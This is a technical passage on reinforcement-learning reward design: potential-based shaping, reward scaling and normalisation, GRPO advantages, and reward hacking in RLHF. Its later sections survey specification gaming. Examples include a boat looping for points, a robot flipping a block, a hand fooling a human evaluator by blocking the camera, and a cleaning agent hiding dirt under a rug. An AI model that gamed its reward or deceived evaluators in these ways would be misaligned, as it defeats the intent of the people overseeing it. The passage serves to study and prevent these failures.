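The cancellation in the proof leaves the potential of the last state, which can change the best policy when an attempt ends. Suppose the corridor also has an exit one step behind the agent, which ends the attempt and gives no reward. If the potential of the exit is mistakenly set to 1, leaving at once gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.49 in shaping rewards. This is more than the 1.46 for reaching the goal, so the best policy is now to leave. A designer is unlikely to write such a potential by hand, but a learned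 potential can easily be nonzero at a final state unless someone fixes it at zero.

Training programs also cut attempts off after a set number of steps. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must be zero at these cutoffs too. The last shaping reward then subtracts whatever potential the agent had built up.

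This condition is easy to overlook, as a recent paper on chip design shows. In *PhysEDA*, Yang (2026) trained a network to place capacitors on a chip. A simulator scores the layout only when all the capacitors are in place, so the potential rates partial layouts, favouring capacitors that are near a measuring point and not bunched together. Yang cites the theorem as a guarantee for any potential, but keeps the potential of the finished layout in the sum. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for finishing with a layout that the potential rates highly. The paper's proof misses this because it compares attempts that end in the same layout, while the task is to choose between layouts.

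The shaping still improved the score of Yang's model on the larger of two grids, from −15.70 to −17.40, where lower is better. Yang also faded the shaping rewards to zero during training, which protected the original task better than the theorem did because only the simulator's score remained at the end.

The shaping reward must also use the same discount factor as the learning algorithm, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) specifies. Suppose the potential rises to 2 on the last square before the goal and is 0 at the goal because the attempt ends there. If both discount factors are 0.99, waiting on the last square earns 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02 per step, or a discounted total of −2 over an endless wait. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and a shaping reward of −2, which total −1, so the agent goes in. If the designer leaves the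 discount factor out of the shaping reward, waiting gives 0 instead, which is better than −1, so the agent never enters.

Whether the potential is bounded matters when attempts have no end. In an endless corridor, a potential that grows by 2% with every step away from the start grows faster than a 1% discount per step can shrink it. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) then grows without limit, and the agent does best to keep walking. With γ = 1, there is no discounting to remove the leftover term, so Klassen's version of the theorem requires every policy to eventually reach a final state with a potential of zero.

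### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. As Bahrpeyma explains, the shaping reward for a move from time k to time k + 1 must be

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

On each move, the agent gains the new state's potential as of its arrival and loses the previous state's potential as of its departure. The next move subtracts the same Φₖ₊₁(s′), so the terms cancel as before and leave −Φ₀(s₀). The potential can be updated from the agent's own value estimates, from human feedback or, in recent work, from a vision-language model.

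Many algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly, which makes it easy to mix up versions of the potential. If a program keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but computes a new one for the state it reached, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the original form of the theorem at that moment, but the rewards then change whenever the potential does, so the values the agent is trying to learn keep changing too. A changing potential also breaks the equivalence with starting Q-values, because no single starting table can reproduce it.

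When the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience, the guarantee applies to an enlarged problem whose state includes those quantities. Bahrpeyma warns that this does not establish that the best policies for the original task stay the same.

### Turning advice into potentials

People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to score every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential. Their method treats the advice as a reward with its sign reversed and learns a value function Φ for it while the agent learns the task. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies on average

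Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′), so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice

The shaping reward then equals the advice, even though it is written as a difference between potentials. They argued that the best policy would not change if Φ started at zero. But the corridor's bonus of 0.1 is also advice, and an agent that receives it never finishes.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the 2015 proof. The potential here depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping lowers the Q-values of different actions by different amounts. To recover the right choice, the agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions. The proof added back the initial potential, which is zero, instead of the current one.

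They confirmed this in a four-square grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that rewarded moving away from it. The original method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration, but a corrected version that added back the current potential found it. When the advice was good, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Its potentials became more negative during training, so it added back a more negative number than the one it had used to compute the earlier shaping rewards. This discouraged the actions that the advice recommended.

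Their remedy, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the reversed advice, and picks the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each attempt until it reaches 0, when the advice stops having any influence. The agent keeps what it has learned so far and continues as an ordinary learner. PIES found the best route despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent given no advice, both in a 20 × 20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart.

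This guarantee is easy to obtain, since any influence that ends early enough leaves the final policy unchanged, given enough further training. Choosing when to end it is harder. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues chose the fading speed separately for each kind of advice, and the best settings removed the bad advice after about 5 attempts and the good advice after about 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the right speed in advance.

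### Shaping that depends on the action

Fading works badly when the agent needs the extra reward throughout training. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are so rare that agents usually get a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus can distort behaviour, for example by attracting the agent to danger. The researchers compared the plain bonus with several methods meant to keep the best policy unchanged.

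One earlier method gives the bonuses during the attempt and subtracts them all at the end, which makes the total potential-based. The final deduction has to be scaled up to offset the discount, by a factor of about 23,000 when γ = 0.99 and the attempt lasts 1,000 steps. Agents trained this way never earned any points in the game. Subtracting each bonus one step after giving it worked better, but not as well as the plain bonus. PIES did well at first, but its performance fell as its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

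Potential-based shaping gives every action in a state the same expected total of shaping rewards. Forbes and colleagues observed that this is more than the task needs. It is enough that good actions stay at least as attractive as before, relative to the alternatives, and that bad ones do not overtake them. Their method, *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), keeps separate estimates of future task rewards, marked E below, and future bonuses, marked I. For each action it computes the bonus that would make the action exactly as attractive as the policy's average:

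threshold = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′)

If the action's expected task return is below the state's average, ADOPS caps the bonus just under the threshold. Otherwise it raises the bonus to at least the threshold. Bonuses already on the correct side of the threshold stay unchanged. Suppose the policy expects 0.5 in task rewards and 2 in bonuses from the current state. One action would lower the expected task rewards to 0.4 but lead to a state with bonuses worth 3 after discounting. The threshold is 0.5 − 0.4 + 2 − 3 = −0.9. An immediate bonus of 0.3 would bring the action's total to 3.7, above the state's average of 2.5, so ADOPS replaces it with slightly less than −0.9, which brings the total to just under 2.5.

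This does not contradict the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because ADOPS uses estimates of each action's value in the particular task. The guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are, since the proof assumes exact values. The proof also assumes that training does not settle on a policy when changing one action in one state would be clearly better.

In Montezuma's Revenge, all versions of ADOPS beat the earlier methods for preserving the best policy. The most successful version phased in the correction gradually, because the estimates are poor early in training. It was the only one reported to beat the plain bonus by a statistically significant margin. The result covers a single game, but it shows that a bonus can be compatible with the original task without fading or cancelling out.

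### Limits of the guarantee

None of these results ensures that shaping speeds up learning. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the value of a state and the Q-values of its actions, which leaves every advantage unchanged. A policy-gradient method with exact advantages would therefore make the same updates with or without shaping. In practice, algorithms have to estimate advantages, and shaping helps if it makes this easier, for instance by giving useful feedback before the agent has found the goal.

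Potential-based shaping can fail to help even when the potential is perfect. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function, V\*, as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid and varied only the starting Q-values. Q-learning improved quickly when they all started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they all started at 1 or all at −1.

This is because under this potential the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less. An agent that starts by expecting 1 gets less than it expected from every action, so it keeps trying them all. One that starts by expecting −1 may get more than it expected from a poor action and repeat it. Wiewiora had already warned that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, since it is equivalent to a bad initial estimate. In the worst case, initial estimates that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the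 problem.

Adding a constant to every nonfinal potential can correct such a mismatch. In theory this doesn't change the best policy, but in Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments it often determined whether the agent learned at all within 250,000 steps. But the correction can have a side effect. When each step gave a reward of −1 and γ was 0.95, cancelling that penalty meant lowering the nonfinal potentials by 20. Because final states must keep a potential of 0, ending an attempt anywhere then earned a reward of about 20, even when time had run out. In some runs the agent learned quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had timed out.

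The size of the potential also matters. With γ = 0.99 and a current potential of 10, a step that makes progress but raises the potential by less than about 0.1 earns a negative shaping reward.

The theorem also does not cover an agent whose training stops early. In the cart-pole task, Müller and Kudenko's potential measured how upright the pole was but did not include the limits of the track. An agent that had learned only what the potential encodes could keep the pole upright while running the cart off the end of the track. Further training would correct this, because the task reward stops when the cart leaves the track. But the theorem does not limit how long this correction takes, and a designer with a fixed training budget may have to use whatever policy the agent has reached.

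Potential-based shaping preserves the best behaviour under the task reward as written, so it does not correct mistakes in that reward. If a sensor at the front door rewards the key robot for flinging the key onto the doormat, a well-chosen potential can help the robot learn to do this faster.

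## How the shape and scale of rewards affect training stability

Two reward functions can have the same best policy but differ greatly in how reliably training finds it. Researchers can measure three kinds of unreliability. Runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting network and the chance events in training, may reach very different levels of performance. A run that is going well may suddenly collapse. Performance may also decline slowly after it seemed to have settled.

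Random seeds alone can change results substantially. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. A designer who compares two reward functions with five runs each can therefore easily mistake luck for an improvement, whether a person or a language model wrote the functions.

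In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with PPO on a learned reward. The quality of Gemma2-9B's answers fell to nothing after about 2,600 steps. The smaller Gemma2-2B's answers got gradually worse after about 10,000 steps, even though its reward kept rising.

### Noise in the gradient

Some instability comes from estimating the gradient with too few informative attempts. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The success rate measured over N attempts has a standard error which, as a fraction of the true rate, is

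√((1 − p) / (pN))

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the relative standard error of the success rate estimated from 1,000 attempts is about 31% if the true rate is 1%, and about 3% if it is 50%. At the 1% rate, reducing the error to 3% would take about 99,000 attempts. The gradient estimate is also noisier at low success rates, because under REINFORCE only successful attempts contribute to it. With about ten successes in 1,000 attempts, the update reinforces whatever those ten had in common, including coincidences.

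Subtracting a learned baseline from the return removes some of the noise in the gradient estimate. In the earlier example, the key robot beside the hook is equally likely to close the gripper, which leads to a delivery 50% of the time, or drive past, which leads to one 10% of the time. If a single parameter, the log-odds of closing the gripper, controls the choice, the true gradient is 0.1. An estimate from one attempt has a standard deviation of 0.25 with the raw return and 0.21 after subtracting the state's value of 0.3.

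A baseline helps much more when part of the return doesn't depend on the action. If every attempt also earned 10 points regardless of what the robot did, the gradient estimate without a baseline would have a standard deviation of about 5.2, fifty times the gradient itself. With the right baseline, the standard deviation would still be 0.21.

A baseline that depends only on the state cannot remove the noise from events after an action. If the robot grasps the key well but has an accident while carrying it to the door, the accident still counts against the grasp. A reward for lifting the key gives feedback on the grasp before the robot carries the key anywhere, but it reduces the noise only if the algorithm gives less weight to later events. If the algorithm adds up the whole return, the accident is still in the sum, and a potential-based shaping reward does no more than a baseline would, because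 it only subtracts Φ(s).

PPO usually gives later events less weight. With the settings Fu and colleagues used for their first experiments, it multiplies an unexpected gain or loss k steps after an action by about 0.949ᵏ, so one that comes 60 steps later counts for only about 4% of its full value. As a result, PPO relies more on the value network, which has to predict how things will turn out after the grasp.

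Dense rewards add noise when the step scores are unreliable. If each of 20 steps is scored with an independent error of 0.3, the sum has an error of about 1.3. A single reward at the end, for a task with a 50% success rate, has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the step errors all go in the same direction, as they might when one flawed model scores every step, the total error can reach 6. Summed step scores have also caused collapses in language-model training, which a later section covers.

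### Clipping and rescaling

The size of the rewards matters because the size of a neural network's updates depends on its error. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that, under ordinary gradient descent on squared errors, doubling the values a network has to predict doubles the updates to its last layer and quadruples the updates to the earlier layers. A learning rate that works well for one reward scale can therefore destabilize training at another.

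Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but Henderson and colleagues found that it could determine whether an agent learned at all. In one set of runs on the HalfCheetah task, DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01. The effect depended on the task and on whether the network normalised its internal signals, so the researchers could not recommend a single scale for all cases.

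The DQN agent, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, had to learn many Atari games with the same settings. Rewards in Pong are never larger than 1, while one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. DQN clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a ghost and a pellet each counted as 1.

Clipping rewards steadies training but changes which behaviour is best. If the agent has time either to catch a ghost for 1,600 points or to eat three pellets, clipping makes the ghost worth 1 and the pellets worth 3 in total, so the best policy ignores the ghost. According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), clipping can amount to maximising the frequency of rewards instead of their sum. This worked well for DQN because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes, many Atari games happen to suit such a strategy, but it may not work as well on other tasks.

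Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt as an alternative. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the network has to predict, and trains the network on

(value − μ) / σ

Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt also rescales the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. Suppose the network outputs 2 while μ is 0 and σ is 1. If μ then rises to 5 and σ to 10, the output becomes −0.3, which converts back to 10 × (−0.3) + 5 = 2. The agent learns from the full rewards, so the objective doesn't change.

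"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" (van Hasselt et al., 2016) compared typical gradient sizes across 57 Atari games, leaving out the most extreme 5%. They varied by a factor of more than a million with raw rewards, almost 10,000 with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, and less than 100 with PopArt, which adaptively normalizes the learning targets instead of clipping rewards. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, it learned to hunt ghosts, which are worth more than pellets in the raw score but the same after clipping.

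Unclipped rewards did not always produce higher scores. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent, trained on unclipped rewards, went straight for a mothership. Destroying it earned many points and advanced the agent to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more over a long game. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so they optimized only for rewards within about the next dozen seconds. With such a short horizon, clipping led to the better strategy even though it distorted the rewards.

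Rescaling matters even more when one network has to learn every game. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent trained with PopArt on unclipped rewards reached a median of 101% of human performance across the 57 games. Without PopArt, the same kind of agent stayed near 0% on unclipped rewards and reached about 60% on clipped ones.

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that later Atari agents mostly used target compression, in which the network learns a squashed version of the values. Large rewards still count for more than small ones, but the method can change which choice ranks highest when outcomes are uncertain. With a square root, for example, a guaranteed 36 points becomes 6, while an even chance of 100 points or nothing becomes 5 on average. The agent would therefore choose the guaranteed 36 points,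 even though the gamble is worth 50 on average.

### Subtracting the average reward

In tasks that never end, most of a state's value may have nothing to do with the state. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, split it into two parts:

value of s = r̄ / (1 − γ) + centred value of s

where r̄ is the policy's average reward per step. Their example is a loop through three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and 0 otherwise, so r̄ is 1. With γ = 0.99 the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A network has to learn the shared 100 very precisely before it can tell the states apart. After subtracting r̄ from every reward, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

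Reward centering subtracts the average reward, r̄, which the agent can estimate from the rewards it has received. In a task of admitting jobs to a group of servers, Q-learning with γ = 0.999 learned values of about 1,400 without centering and about 0.5 with it. Naik and colleagues also added different constants, from −8 to 8, to all the rewards, which does not change the best policy in an endless task. These shifts greatly changed how ordinary Q-learning behaved but had little effect on the centered version.

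Subtracting the average reward r̄ from each reward loses much of its benefit when r̄ is poorly estimated, because an error of k shifts every value by k / (1 − γ). In one experiment, the agent learned about one policy from data collected by another, and its running average of the rewards settled near 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25. With γ = 0.99, this error shifts the values by 25. Estimating r̄ from value errors instead of a running average largely corrected the problem.

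Centering rewards is unsafe in tasks that end. Suppose an agent in a maze gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal. The average reward is −1, so every centered reward is 0 and every policy earns the same total, including one that never reaches the goal.

### Dividing by a group's standard deviation

GRPO rescales the rewards separately for each question. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 ≈ 2.65, and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one does. In a group of 64, a single correct answer gets an advantage of about 7.9.

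*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised GRPO's division of advantages by the standard deviation of each question's rewards as a "question-level difficulty bias". The division gives questions different weights depending on how often the model solves them. Reinforcement learning programs often normalise advantages, but they typically use the statistics of a whole batch, which rescales all questions alike. A modified method, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by standard deviation. It also omits a division by answer length, which makes the penalty on each token of a wrong answer smaller when the answer is longer.

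It is easy to overstate the effect on difficult questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes the advantages as larger in nearly unanimous groups than in evenly split ones. This is true only of the minority answer. The average size of the advantages is 0.66 when one answer in eight is correct and 1 when four are. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, a group's whole update before any clipping or penalty is

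σ × (average direction for correct answers − average direction for wrong answers)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and an answer's direction is the change in parameters that would make it more likely. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so its factor is σ² instead of σ. A group with one success in eight therefore has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. The division gives groups with rare successes more relative weight than plain averaging does, but evenly split groups still have the largest weight.

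The division also changes the objective. With large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate p. Raising the success rate on one question from 5% to 11% then increases the objective more than raising it on another from 50% to 60%, although the second change produces more correct answers.

A designer may want this emphasis. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of training on 6,000 problems with realistic difficulties, the hardest quarter reached a 99% success rate with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so the simulation could not capture how progress on one problem can help or harm another in a language model.

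*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight answers, the standard deviation is either 0 or at least 0.33, but learned scores have no such lower limit. If seven answers score 0.500 and one scores 0.501, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get, even if the difference is only a scoring error.

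### Learned rewards that are too flat or too large

Training from human feedback commonly uses a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can still learn very slowly from an accurate reward model.

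If a reward model gives three answers scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order may be perfect, but without GRPO's division the advantages are at most 0.01 and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to

(variance of the reward)^(−1/3)

The variance here is over the answers the language model tends to write at the start of training. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 makes the lower bound ten times as long. Low variance is a separate problem from gradient noise, because the proof assumes exact gradients. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of a small gradient but does not make the gradient larger. A success-only reward at a 1% success rate has both problems, since its variance is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 50%.

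An experiment tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models whose rewards were on the same scale. A high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement and defined the true reward. One of the tested models ranked every pair of answers correctly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.11. Another ranked only 66% of the pairs of the language model's own answers correctly, but its rewards had a variance of 0.63. The true reward rose considerably faster with the less accurate model.

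Training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26, was also slower than training on some of the proxies for the first couple of passes through the data. With longer training on the proxies, the true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. High variance speeds up learning, but whether the agent learns the right thing depends on the reward's accuracy. The variance also depends on the answers being scored, so a reward model that works well for training one language model may train another slowly.

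Fu and colleagues studied the opposite fault, scores that become too large. PPO's value network minimises squared errors, so very high scores can dominate its training. Bad value estimates then produce bad advantages and excessive changes to the policy. Their remedy, Preference as Reward (PAR), passes each score through a sigmoid function:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

The reward is sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r_ref is its score for an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. The reward is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when r is higher by 2, 0.98 when it is higher by 4, and 0.9997 when it is higher by 8. It rises fastest when the scores are about equal, as they are when training begins, and the policy gains almost nothing by raising an already high score.

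The first experiments trained Gemma2-2B for one pass through a dataset of human-style preferences. With raw scores, a judging model preferred the trained model to the starting model in only 0.1% of comparisons, after adjustment for length. The figure was 71% with PAR and 67% with scores rescaled between their running minimum and maximum. With scores clipped to within one standard deviation of their running mean, it ended at 0%, probably because the mean rose with the scores and raised the cap.

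On a second dataset, PAR prevented the collapse of Gemma2-9B and a similar one in Llama3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B-Base remained stable with or without it. The effect was smaller under GRPO, which supports Fu and colleagues' explanation because GRPO has no value network. PAR did little to improve the best version of a model reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping later versions good, so it mattered less when training stopped.

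A single final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. This simpler argument gives stronger support than their theorem, which at γ = 0.999 guarantees only that the variance of the returns is below one million.

Like clipping, the sigmoid changes which policy is best. A policy that always leads by 2 earns 0.88, while one that leads by 8 half the time and trails by 2 otherwise earns an average of only 0.56, despite its higher average lead of 3. The designer accepts this change because very high scores are the most likely to reflect a flaw in the reward model. The variance of the scores also shrinks as they approach the upper limit, so learning slows where the reward model is least reliable.

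### Rewards that change during training

A value network has a moving target even under a fixed reward function, because values depend on the policy and the policy keeps improving. A changing reward moves the target further. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and an agent's exploration bonus falls from 1 per step to 0.5. The bonus's contribution to the value of each state then falls from 100 to 50. The network's existing estimates are all too high by 50, while the differences between good and bad actions may be smaller than 1.

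When an exploration bonus shrinks during training, the value network's estimates become outdated. They can take a long time to correct because the network learns each state's value partly from its own estimate for the next state, which is also outdated. Algorithms that store past steps may also keep training on the old bonus. Centering rewards can correct for a change that is the same in every state, but exploration bonuses usually shrink faster in familiar states. Gradually removing a shaping reward causes the same problem on a planned schedule.

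Normalisation can itself disrupt a network's estimates. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to output whole numbers up to 1,023, with 65,535 appearing once in every thousand examples. When they updated the normalisation parameters μ and σ without rescaling the last layer, each rare large number made the predictions for the ordinary numbers worse. Rescaling the last layer, as PopArt does, prevented this. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still an open question how quickly a reward can adapt without destabilising learning.

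Changes in reward size can affect training more when rewards are dense than when they are sparse. Cutting a single final reward from 1 to 0.5 changes a state's value by at most 0.5, but the same cut to a reward given at each of 100 steps can change it by 50. The common claim that dense rewards stabilise training therefore holds when step rewards are accurate, fixed and keep returns in a moderate range, and the algorithm gives more weight to nearby feedback. If step rewards are noisy, large or changing, a single score at the end can be more stable. How much dense rewards improve stability is uncertain, because Henderson and colleagues varied the scale of rewards and Fu and colleagues varied their shape, but neither group compared dense and sparse versions of the same reward.

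## How badly shaped rewards come about and how agents exploit them

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but many designers add other kinds of bonuses, and the task reward itself can be wrong. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming. In the best-known cases, one can trace the wrong behaviour to a specific term in the reward.

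### Bonuses an agent can collect again and again

The aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Its agent instead found a lagoon where it circled repeatedly, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

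The points for targets caused this behaviour because the targets kept reappearing. Hitting more targets roughly means getting further for someone who drives the course once, but a boat that circles in one place can keep scoring until time runs out.

The target points were the game's own score, and there was no separate task reward for them to shape, although Krakovna and colleagues describe them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The reward needed a term for finishing, because making the points potential-based would have cancelled them out and left the agent with no reason to race.

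In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021, *Policy invariant explicit shaping*).

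Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained, the goal is 1,000 metres away and the circle has a radius of 30 metres. Each lap takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer to the goal, which earns a reward, and then 60 metres further away, which brings no penalty. After 17 laps the agent has earned more than it would by riding straight to the goal. The corridor bonus for stepping forward had the same flaw, and the same repair works here.

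### Subgoals, missing costs and faulty simulators

In a Lego-stacking task from the collection, a robot arm was meant to put a red block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block, presumably to stop the arm from earning reward by holding the block in the air. The arm turned the red block over instead, so that its bottom face pointed upwards. If the two blocks are equally tall, stacking and flipping both leave the bottom face one block's height above the table, so they earn the same reward, but flipping is much easier.

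The arm could achieve the subgoal of raising the bottom face without achieving the overall goal. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Each requirement closes a loophole, but a designer can easily forget one.

Agents can also exploit a reward that a person supplies. In one case, a simulated hand had to grasp an object while a human evaluator watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

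Some reward functions leave out harmful outcomes. The boat's fires and collisions lost it too few points to make circling a bad strategy. Driving on real roads involves many more harms that a designer could forget, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. A good drive depends on progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car and the comfort of passengers, as well as effects on pedestrians, cyclists and residents. An omitted outcome does not affect the reward, so an agent may sacrifice a great deal of it for a tiny gain in an outcome that does.

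A faulty simulator can also cause a reasonable reward to reinforce the wrong behavior. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Fixing the simulator would stop this trick, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the environment, which can also occur outside simulators. For example, the designer of a traffic-routing system might wrongly assume that the roads' control software has no security holes. Designers rarely write such assumptions down and are often unaware of making them.

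### A gridworld with a built-in loophole

Researchers usually discover such loopholes after training. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) deliberately builds one into the task and tests a remedy. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt, including covered ones. The true reward counts the units of dirt that reach the bin.

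Tests of two hand-written policies confirmed that the sensor did not distinguish cleaning up dirt from hiding it. Over 20 random layouts, the policy that covered all the dirt finished with an average sensor score of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while the policy that delivered dirt finished with 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units.

Osei then trained a DQN agent for 500 episodes on one fixed layout. Its reward was the change in the sensor score, plus potential-based shaping for approaching dirt and the bin. The trained agent covered two units of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

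The revised reward deducted 2 points whenever the agent covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying a unit at the end. Covering a cell raises the sensor score by 1, so the agent now lost 1 point overall each time it did so. After 800 episodes, the new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. Both agents had a final sensor score of 23, so the sensor alone would not have distinguished them.

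Osei also proved that in this gridworld

gain in sensor score = units delivered + units covered + units still carried at the end

The equation holds because the robot can make dirt disappear from the sensor's view only in these three ways. The last two terms are the events that the remedy penalises, so the penalty measures the gap between proxy and true reward exactly. For the first agent, the equation is 2 = 0 + 2 + 0. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells, so a gain of 2 should give a final score of 22, not the reported 23. For the second agent, Osei reports a gain of 3, two deliveries and one penalised event. The agent never covered dirt, so it must have been carrying a unit at the end, although the paper says it abandoned none.

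Discounting gives the agent a reason to do this. Picking up dirt earns 1 point immediately, while the 2-point deduction comes only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, a deduction 14 steps away is worth 2 × 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.98 points, which is less than the point gained. Picking up dirt at least 14 steps before the end therefore increases the agent's discounted return even if it never delivers the dirt.

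A hard limit would give a stronger guarantee than a penalty. If the program stops the agent after K penalised events, the number of deliveries is at least the gain in sensor score minus K in every episode. Osei did not test a hard limit. An agent that stands still also satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee limits cheating but does not ensure that the agent cleans anything.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the second agent also trained for 300 more episodes, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei describes demonstrations only for this agent. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote them, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. This suggests that the penalty removed the reason to hide dirt, while the demonstrations taught the agent to deliver it. The penalty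 was exact only because Osei knew every loophole in advance. OpenAI could have written a similar penalty for the boat only if it had already known about the lagoon.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Designers commonly train an agent, watch it for loopholes and adjust the reward. Booth and colleagues studied the effects of this process in their grid world of food and water. Each reward function there has four numbers: the rewards for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true measure of success is the number of steps without hunger, out of 200 per episode. As a sparse reward, it would be 0, 0, 1, 1.

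They tried 5,196 combinations of numbers with Q-learning, training ten agents on each, and ranked the combinations by how long the agents went without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which, when there are no ties, is the share of pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

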